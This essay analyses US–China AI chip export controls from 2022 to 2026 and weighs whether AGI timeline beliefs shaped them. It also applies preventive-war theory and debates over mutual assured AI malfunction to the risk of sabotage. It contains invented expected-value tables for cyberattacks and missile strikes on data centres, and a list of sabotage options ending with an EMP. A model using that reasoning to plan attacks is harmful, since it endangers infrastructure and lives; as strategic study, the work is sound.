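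Anthropic's case has another weak point. The paper rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But if 2028 isn't a finish line, China's chip industry in 2035 matters too, and Anthropic has to show that the controls won't do more harm later than good now. Anthropic answers that China's chipmakers still have no EUV machines and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale, despite years of heavy spending by Beijing. That argument is persuasive for the rest of this decade but much less so for 2040.

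Both of the paper's scenarios also assume transformative AI will arrive by 2028, and they differ mainly in whether Washington tightens the controls. Neither tests whether tight controls would be worthwhile if that date were wrong. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter article, accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith. The criticism is fair at least when applied to the 2028 date.

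Both sides also have money at stake. Huang's company sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would buy them. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that full self-improvement could come within two years, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier. These interests are a reason to check both forecasts against the evidence, but they don't make either forecast wrong.

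### The case for loosening the controls

A forecast of slower progress leads to a very different policy. In *If superintelligence isn't imminent*, a February commentary for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy (2026) answered Sullivan and Feldman's question about superintelligence by saying that AI seemed to have reached a plateau. Sullivan had called the decision to license H200 sales "nuts". MacCarthy replied that the strictest controls made sense only if superintelligence was close and needed chips that China couldn't get elsewhere, because delaying China by a few years might then give the United States a permanent advantage.

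By early 2026, MacCarthy argued, that no longer looked likely. Adding data, parameters and compute was producing only modest gains on benchmarks. Progress was coming from useful applications, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Chinese companies had built capable models despite the controls, and Zhipu had built its GLM-5 entirely with Chinese chips. Strict controls would therefore achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market. MacCarthy still wanted some restrictions, and described a licensing system that capped sales to China at half the number sold to American customers and required checks to prevent military use.

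The premise that AI had reached a plateau was wrong, and there was evidence against it even when MacCarthy wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, found that AI's benchmark results had already outpaced what most forecasters expected in the near term. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By September, Amodei (2026) was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

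Better coding tools helped labs speed up their work on the models, though MacCarthy had counted those tools as a sign that progress was moving from the models to applications.

He is still right that if AI leveled off for a decade, the AGI case for strict controls would be weak. But rapid progress in 2026 makes the top half of the table of eight worlds more likely than it looked in February, though it doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. That half contains the only world where Sullivan and Feldman want controls as tight as Washington can enforce.

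MacCarthy's other two arguments don't depend on a plateau, but they have also become weaker. Chinese labs did build good models under the controls, though often with smuggled or rented American chips. GLM-5 is a better example for him because it shows that a lab can build a strong model on Chinese chips alone, but it doesn't show that China can make enough of those chips to keep up. Beijing has also spent much of 2026 rejecting Nvidia's H200, so looser American rules alone would not win back the Chinese market for Nvidia.

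Acting on a mistaken forecast that AI progress will plateau can also have lasting effects. If Nvidia sold an H200 to a Chinese lab in 2026 because superintelligence seemed distant, the chip would probably still be running in 2028.

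## Have beliefs about timelines changed chip policy?

A forecast can justify a chip control without having caused it. If beliefs about AI timelines drove American policy, Washington should have tightened its controls when AGI seemed to get closer and loosened them when it seemed to recede. The record since 2022 fits this only in part:

| Date | Decision | Effect on the controls | Had AGI come to seem closer over the previous year? |
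|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | Tighter | Somewhat |
| October 2023 | Update | Tighter | Yes, a lot |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Tighter | Yes |
| May 2025 | Repeal of the diffusion rule | Looser | Yes |
| December 2025 | Approval of H200 sales to China | Looser | Not clearly |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule and Entity List additions | Tighter | Yes |

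Believing that chips decide how good AI gets is also different from believing that AGI is near. An official could expect AGI in 2060 and still want to deny China chips, because better AI would help China's military long before then. People often treat evidence of the first belief as evidence of the second.

### October 2022: scaling laws before ChatGPT

The Biden administration published its chip controls on October 7, 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, but the bureau did not mention AGI.

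Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, thinks AI was the main reason for the controls. MacCarthy's Brookings commentary quotes him as saying that "the real cause" was that the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, had concluded that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". On Miller's account, the administration had noticed scaling laws, the regular pattern by which a model's errors shrink as developers train it with more compute, and so aimed the controls at the chips that AI developers use.

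Good evidence supports this. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". A 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan, who joined the White House in 2021, described AI as the product of data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that computing power was the best suited of the three to export controls.

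The rule's technical details suggest that the Bureau was worried about both AI and weapons. A chip needed a licence if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. That data rate matters when engineers connect thousands of chips to train a large model. But the Bureau also restricted supplies for any Chinese supercomputer that could do 100 quadrillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers. Physicists need 64-bit numbers to simulate a nuclear explosion or a hypersonic missile, while labs train language models using 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. This means the military reasons were not just a pretext for restricting AI.

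None of this shows that officials thought AGI was near, and most experts didn't. In the summer of 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. The administration also put much of its effort into controls on chipmaking equipment, which take five or six years to affect AI, and didn't restrict remote access, although limits on it can work within days. Those choices make sense as preparation for a long competition, but would be strange if officials expected AGI within three years.

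### October 2023: a shorter forecast and a loophole

When AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast date for an even chance had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The Bureau tightened its chip controls that month. MacCarthy attributes the tighter controls, and the later diffusion rule, to a belief that superintelligence might be only a few years away and would need chips that only the United States had.

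This is plausible. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to keep China from getting chips that could fuel breakthroughs in AI. But another reason for the update was to close a loophole. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia had designed two chips for China, the A800 and the H800, that exchanged data just slowly enough to escape the licence requirement. The H800 did the arithmetic for AI as fast as the H100. The update dropped the condition on data exchange, so both chips now needed a licence. Any government serious about the 2022 controls would have wanted to close this loophole, whatever it thought about AGI.

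### January 2025: the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, is the decision that best fits a belief in short timelines. It left 18 close allies mostly free to buy chips and kept the restrictions on China. Most other countries could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

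Officials again mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and they wanted the most advanced AI to stay in the United States and allied countries. The control on model weights is better evidence of what they expected, because a government has little reason to guard weights unless it thinks the model will soon be a strategic asset.

Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI until Biden left office, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected systems that would fit the term AGI to arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He also thought that keeping the United States' lead was fundamental to national security. He is the clearest public example of a senior official who expected AGI soon and worked on strict chip controls. But he had argued for controls on computing power since 2020, so his forecast may have strengthened a view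 he already held.

Companies lobbied on both sides. Nvidia called the diffusion rule misguided, while Anthropic asked the new Trump administration to keep it and tighten parts of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that China would need millions of chips to build it. Officials heard about short timelines partly through lobbying, so the effects of the two on policy are hard to separate.

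### Why did Washington loosen the controls in 2025?

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and American allies had protested. The repeal removed a limit on the foreign data centres from which Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips, though it didn't let Nvidia ship any more chips to China.

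Policy on direct sales to China went back and forth. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 update. In July, soon after Jensen Huang met Trump, it reversed the decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Trade explains the reversal much better than beliefs about AGI do, since nobody's forecast changed enough between April and July to account for it. China had begun to require licences for rare earths in April, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the H20 decision was part of the deal over magnets.

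This doesn't fit well with a simple link between timelines and controls. By almost any public measure, AGI seemed closer in 2025 than in 2022, and the heads of several labs were predicting it within a few years. If short timelines made governments tighten controls, the controls of 2025 should have been the strictest yet.

One reply, which is partly true, is that the officials in charge didn't believe the forecasts. In August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong and that the leading models were converging in performance. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Both wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology, and on that view selling chips abroad is a way to gain influence.

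But Sacks and Krishnan wrote this after the repeal and after the H20 reversal, so they may have been justifying a policy they preferred for other reasons. Sacks did expect AI to improve quickly. Earlier in 2025 he had said that better algorithms, better chips and more chips could together bring a millionfold gain in four years. But he doubted that one developer would use AI to improve itself and leave everyone else behind. Someone who expects very capable AI soon, but no decisive lead, has little reason to give up sales for an advantage of a few months. So beliefs about AI probably did matter in 2025, though when officials expected AGI may have mattered less than what they expected to happen when it arrived.

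### December 2025: the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 per cent. He said this would support American jobs, benefit taxpayers and protect national security. He gave no forecast for AGI. Bloomberg reported that officials thought the risk was low because Huawei already offered comparable systems.

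The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule in January 2026. The department would now consider export applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule limited exports to half the volume sold to American customers, a generous limit for a government that wants to preserve a large compute gap.

PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives figures that a House committee released in November. By May 11, 2026, the department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips, either Nvidia H200s or a similar AMD chip. The two companies had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. If they had delivered every approved chip, China's total compute would have grown by roughly a third, equivalent to about six weeks under the lag formula.

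The approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The H200 decision is therefore nearly as hard to explain by fear of China's army as by beliefs about AGI.

Trade bargaining fits better than a change in beliefs about AGI. China sharply widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, and the two governments agreed a truce at the end of that month. Washington then stopped adding names to the Entity List, one of its main tools. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the additions of November 2026 were the first since October 2025. The list covers suppliers of weapons parts as well as AI companies, and a change of mind about AGI alone would have given Washington no reason to stop adding the weapons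 suppliers.

Still, the H200 was an odd concession, because Beijing soon restricted imports of it. Nvidia wanted the sales much more than the Chinese government did, and Huang had easy access to Trump. Lobbying probably had a large influence, although it's hard to separate from the influence of trade because the same president was handling both.

### November 2026: the Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, had reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Catalini and Rugaber's *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*. The Commerce Department had been looking into it since 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but that Commerce "has the pen".

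Accounts differ on why Commerce waited. Rhodium Group relays reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. A person familiar with the investigation told Catalini and Rugaber that Nvidia had not intervened. The New York Times reported that Lutnick, who is reportedly close to Huang, had resisted tighter limits on chips.

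The Democrats swept the midterm elections on November 3. Many people read the result as a referendum on Trump's presidency, and Democratic leaders called it a rebuke of corruption in his inner circle and of an overly powerful technology lobby. US intelligence reportedly suspects Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, of being a Chinese spy. China has denied the spying allegations, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Trump said Jensen Huang had told him he had no idea of any such suspicion. On November 11, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room. Jensen Huang resigned the next day.

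According to a Reuters report cited in Mollman (2026), *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus*, White House officials were discussing by November 13 whether to push Lutnick out. The remote-access rule came out three days later. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said, unusually, that the Treasury and the NSC had directed and written the rule. On November 23 the Commerce Department finally put Megaspeed and six other entities on the list, hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back.

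The scandal is enough to explain the listing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the Bureau's stated reason was a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. Several departments had already accepted that argument, and in November Commerce's resistance to it became untenable.

### Did the scandal produce the remote-access rule?

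Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. It was the first, but officials had started work on it well before the scandal or the elections. By late August, The Information had reported in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* that the Trump administration was preparing a rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in September 2024.

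The scandal and the elections probably explain why the rule came out in mid-November, and why the Treasury and the NSC had taken over writing it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* pointed out around November 12 that a tough rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense scrutiny from Congress, where the Democrats were about to take over. None of this explains why officials had wanted the rule in August.

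Trade bargaining doesn't explain the rule well either. It came out days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so it may have been meant as leverage. But Washington had extended its truce with Beijing only a week earlier, and a government that cared mainly about rare earths would probably have waited until after the summit.

Officials' stated reasons for the rule would make sense on almost any timeline. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule's term "super intelligence" comes from an order that Trump signed on September 29, which kept the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Amodei and Huang both signed Trump's document, though they disagree about nearly everything to do with chip sales and self-improvement.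 People can also want to keep a lead in AI whether they expect AGI in two years or in forty. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to close loopholes and protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

The contents of the rule are better evidence. It cuts off a quick source of compute that provided up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, which suggests officials were worried about advanced models rather than trying to hurt Chinese technology companies in general. Officials were drafting the rule in the summer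 of 2026, when, by Amodei's account, AI had begun to advance much faster. Belief in short timelines may well have contributed to the rule.

Bessent's next statements count against this. He had pressed harder in public for action than anyone else in the cabinet, and on November 13 he said that Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chips above H100s (Catalini and Rugaber 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). But the H200 is better than the H100, and Trump had approved its sale. A week later, after returning from Asia, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. Someone who expected AGI within two years would hardly have ignored the hundreds of thousands of H200s approved for sale.

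### What can the sequence show about cause?

Four of the six decisions in the table tightened the controls at a time when AGI seemed to be getting closer. That sounds like decent evidence for the influence of timelines until one asks what a government with other motives would have done. Suppose a government that acts on short timelines tightens 80 per cent of the time, while one that cares only about China's army tightens 60 per cent of the time. (Both figures are invented.) Each tightening then multiplies the odds in favour of the timelines explanation by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each loosening multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Starting from even odds, four tightenings and two loosenings give

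1.33^4 × 0.5^2 = 0.79

or a probability of 44 per cent, slightly lower than before. Different assumptions would give a different answer, but the basic difficulty remains: tightening is weak evidence because so many motives lead to it.

Timeline forecasts also shortened fairly steadily throughout this period, so they can't by themselves explain why policy reversed in 2025 and again in 2026. The change of president in January 2025 explains more, though Trump's officials differed from Biden's on trade, allies and regulation as well as on AGI.

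The absence of AGI from official documents is also weak evidence. American export law allows controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so lawyers at the Bureau have good reason to write about missiles and cyberattacks even if the officials who ordered a rule talk mostly about superintelligence. Miller's account of 2022 is valuable because it covers what officials concluded among themselves, but it is one historian's reading, and it is about scaling laws, not a date for AGI.

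The belief that compute drives AI progress has the strongest case for having influenced chip policy. It helps explain why Washington singled out AI chips in 2022 and has never returned to unrestricted sales, even under a president who likes to give up controls in exchange for concessions. The case that short timelines made the controls tighter rests mostly on the diffusion rule and, more doubtfully, on the remote-access rule. Rare earths, elections and a scandal at Nvidia usually explain the timing of decisions better than either belief does.

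A better test would be an official who changed their forecast first and their policy afterwards. Neither Buchanan nor Sacks fits, because Buchanan favoured controls on computing power years before he gave his forecast, and Sacks dismissed a rapid take-off only after the administration had begun to loosen controls. Trump made the H200 decision, and his administration then closed off remote access. He has renamed AI "super intelligence" but has not said when he expects it to be superintelligent.

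## Would expecting AGI soon make sabotage or attack more likely?

Fear that a rival is about to build AGI might give a government a reason to wreck that rival's data centres. Elections and rare earths would not, though they can explain why Washington tightens or loosens a chip control. Political scientists have studied preventive attacks for decades, and their models help to show which beliefs about AGI would be dangerous. The date when AGI arrives matters less than how suddenly power would shift afterwards.

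### Why a rising power can't promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a deal that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments that know this may still fight. Suppose Beijing expects AGI to make the United States much stronger within two years. Washington could sincerely promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could enforce the promise, and once it was stronger it would have good reason to demand more. If both governments foresee this, Beijing may prefer to fight while it still has a decent chance of winning.

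In this argument, the weakening state fears the peace it would have to accept later. It doesn't have to expect an invasion, and neither side has to misjudge the other. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. He thinks this worry made them much more willing to risk war but didn't cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, put the argument in a more general form. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning will jump by Δ before the two sides next bargain. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state attacks when

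Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy 20 per cent of what is at stake, a jump in probability of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause an attack. If it would destroy half or more, as a nuclear war surely would, no jump is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 percentage points.

The risk of an attack depends a great deal on how quickly AGI shifts the military balance. Suppose AGI will eventually raise America's chance of winning a war with China from 50 to 90 per cent, a war would destroy 20 per cent of what the two countries are fighting over, and they bargain once a year. If the whole shift happens in one year, China attacks. If it takes eight years, the shift is only 5 points a year, and China does better to keep bargaining. AGI that arrived in 2028 but spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces would therefore be less dangerous than AGI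 that arrived in 2035 and changed the military balance in months. People who expect AGI soon often expect a sudden change too, so the two beliefs are easy to confuse.

Chip controls could make the shift in power larger, because a country with many more chips can run many more automated researchers. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals take some as compensation. Selling chips to China would be a rough modern equivalent, and withholding them widens the gap instead. Controls therefore give American labs more time but also make China somewhat more afraid, at least if Beijing believes that AGI will be decisive.

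Secrecy adds to the problem. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies another of Fearon's explanations for war, that states hide their strength and so disagree about who would win. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. As labs keep their best models private for longer, rivals will find it harder to agree on how strong each side is.

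### When would an attack pay?

A simple condition shows what a government would have to believe. An attack pays if

q × s × L > C

Here q is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive lead, s is the chance that the attack prevents it, L is the loss avoided, and C is the expected loss from attacking, including from retaliation.

Set the loss at 100. Suppose one government puts a 60 per cent chance on its rival reaching AGI within three years, and another puts it at 6 per cent. Both think there is an even chance that AGI would bring a decisive lead, so q is 30 per cent for the first government and 3 per cent for the second. With invented figures for three kinds of attack, the condition gives:

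| Attack | Chance it works | Cost | Chance of a decisive lead needed | Government expecting AGI soon (30%) | Government expecting AGI later (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on training runs | 20% | 3 | 15% | Attacks | Holds back |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 50% | 40 | 80% | Holds back | Holds back |
| Missile strikes on hardened, scattered data centres | 30% | 40 | Over 100% | Holds back | Holds back |

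The shorter forecast is enough to justify the cyberattack but not the missile strikes. The strikes have an expected loss of 40, of which 30 comes from a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 200, and 10 from everything else. If the data centres are hard enough to destroy, no AGI forecast justifies the strikes.

The estimate of nuclear risk matters as much as the AGI forecast. If the government convinces itself that the chance of nuclear war is only 2 per cent, the expected loss from the ordinary missile strikes falls to 14. The strikes are then worth launching if the chance of a decisive lead is above 28 per cent, so the government that expects AGI soon would launch them.

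*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) reaches a similar result with a formal model, which it also applies to trade wars. In the model, a preventive war is more likely when the shift in power is larger or the cost of conflict is lower, and above a certain cost there is no incentive to start one. This fits the behavior of both governments, which have so far kept to the less costly steps on the ladder of chip conflict, at least in public.

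Timelines also affect whether an attack can work, because most attacks would only delay the rival. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and sabotage delays the leader by eight months. The follower could then get AGI first if it was due within the year, but if it was due in 2040, the leader would have more than a decade to recover and strong reason to retaliate. A government that expects AGI in 2040 also has time to try slower measures, such as an equipment ban.

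Even a delay of a few months would take a lot of destruction. By the lag formula, destroying Huawei's Horinger data centre, with its 3 per cent of Chinese companies' compute, would set them back only about five days. To set them back six months, an attacker would have to destroy roughly two-thirds of their compute, some of which is in other countries. This is crude, since losing the one cluster that was training a new model could hurt far more than its share of the chips suggests. A hacker who quietly corrupted a training run might also do more damage than a missile. (Taiwan's chip factories are a much more concentrated target, but attacking them would stop new chips and leave existing ones running.)

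Governments already treat data centres as military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, so the bombing is weak evidence of whether a country at peace would start a conflict over AI.

### Which beliefs raise the risk most?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

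The first variable is how leaders expect the balance of power to shift. According to Clark, leaders who expect AGI to spread slowly may think they have time to catch up, while those who expect recursive self-improvement to change the military balance very quickly may fear being permanently weak.

Burdette and Demelash then ask how effective preventive strategies would be. A country can make attacks on itself less effective by spreading its data centres out, hardening them and building spare ones, so that AGI doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. In the table above, this lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 per cent to 30 per cent.

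The third variable is how much an attack would harm the attacker. An attack makes little sense if it starts a general war that leaves the attacker as badly off as the rival's AGI would have.

The last is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether that means war or just excessive demands from a stronger rival. Suppose a government expects to lose 40 by launching missile strikes now, but thinks there is an even chance that it will have to fight the same war later anyway. The strikes then add only 20 to its expected losses, and the chance of a decisive lead needed to justify them falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Chip controls could matter here even if they don't slow China much, because each new ban gives Beijing another reason to think that Washington will always be hostile.

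According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is more likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The passages don't include an early arrival date among these beliefs. Expecting AGI soon makes the other beliefs more urgent, but a leader who expected it next year and thought it would only be a better search engine would have no reason to attack over it.

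Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI already knows it works and may have better weapons because of it. If they are right, getting AGI first could make the United States the more likely attacker, and China's chips would be natural targets. More chips would bring China closer to breaking the monopoly, but they would also be harder to destroy if they were spread across many sites.

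The belief that AGI will be decisive may well be wrong. Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defence against them (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). Nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. A country with AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, a country that attacked to stop a rival from getting AGI first would avoid a much smaller loss than the worst fears suggest.

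This is a strong argument about what AGI could do, but governments act on what they believe it could do. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, because it would shorten that period and give everyone similar expectations. Short timelines could then reduce the risk of war, but her argument applies only if the race is open as well as fast. If labs automate their research in secret, rivals will have less time and no better information.

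Policymakers' disbelief in superintelligence probably makes sabotage or attack somewhat less likely for now. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They think this could change if a rival's leading AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Governments might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic is far short of that, but evidence like it could make superintelligence harder to dismiss.

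Clark concludes from the RAND study that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that keeping this from them seems crazy. The solution may be to tell them about the obstacles too. Leaders who have heard that AGI could be decisive are more dangerous if they haven't also heard that an attack on scattered data centres would probably fail.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

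*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) puts Burdette's work at the low end of estimates of preventive conflict and work by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high end. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In 2025 the three proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country tried to get superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying. They thought AI projects were already vulnerable enough for this deterrence to exist.

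Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps and puts a probability on each, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Delaney's probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
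| The United States backs down | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. That could mean war, or just that American labs carry on in underground data centres. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that MAIM can fail dangerously even if its account of China's motives is right.

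Delaney thinks the first step depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves too suddenly, China may not notice in time, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead. He thinks a take-off lasting months to years is most likely to provoke an attack. He adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might miss the warning signs.

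His list of possible attacks also shows why a low-risk attack that works is hard to find. It starts with cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics across the United States. Such a pulse might set American AI back by years even if labs had spread out their data centres, but causing it would be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

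Critics mostly accept that a government might want to sabotage a rival's AI, but they doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, see it coming and tell who is responsible, and the victim can be confident that its own missiles will survive and get through. AI progress has no moment comparable to a launch. If an American lab adds 5 per cent more chips each month, no particular month gives China an obvious reason to strike. China might also miss a hidden project, or attack and find that the lab had moved its work elsewhere.

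China's threat also has to be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might reasonably decide that nuclear retaliation was a greater risk than American domination, and if Washington expects them to think so, the threat won't deter it.

A commenter defending the proposal replied that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a recognisable red line. The research would probably take months, so rivals would have time to notice and disrupt it. This is the best candidate so far, but AI already does a growing share of the work at leading labs, so an intelligence agency would have to tell from outside whether people were still making the important decisions.

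RAND researchers have a more basic objection, which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) and Mazarr has since extended in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each government watching the other's labs for signs of a breakthrough. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without using nuclear weapons.

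Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country complete dominance. If he is right, Powell's condition for war would rarely hold. The faster progress of 2026 weakens his case somewhat, because gains in AI research could speed up gains in everything else. But factories, laboratories and armies would still take time to turn better AI into power, and that delay would make bargaining possible.

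Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the greatest danger is the leader's ability to invent and field new superweapons faster than anyone else, rather than any particular superweapon. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it is a good reason to expect rivals to be afraid, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would make them safer.

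Sabotage could also become routine without deterring anyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the basic version, a prisoner's dilemma, both choose sabotage even though cooperation gives the most economic growth. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. Shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible.

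Surprisingly, repeated rounds don't help, even though players who meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests a possible reason. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A player killed by the first betrayal can't punish it later, so the threat of future punishment offers no protection. Whether a race to AGI is similar depends on whether coming second would be fatal, which Fearon doubts.

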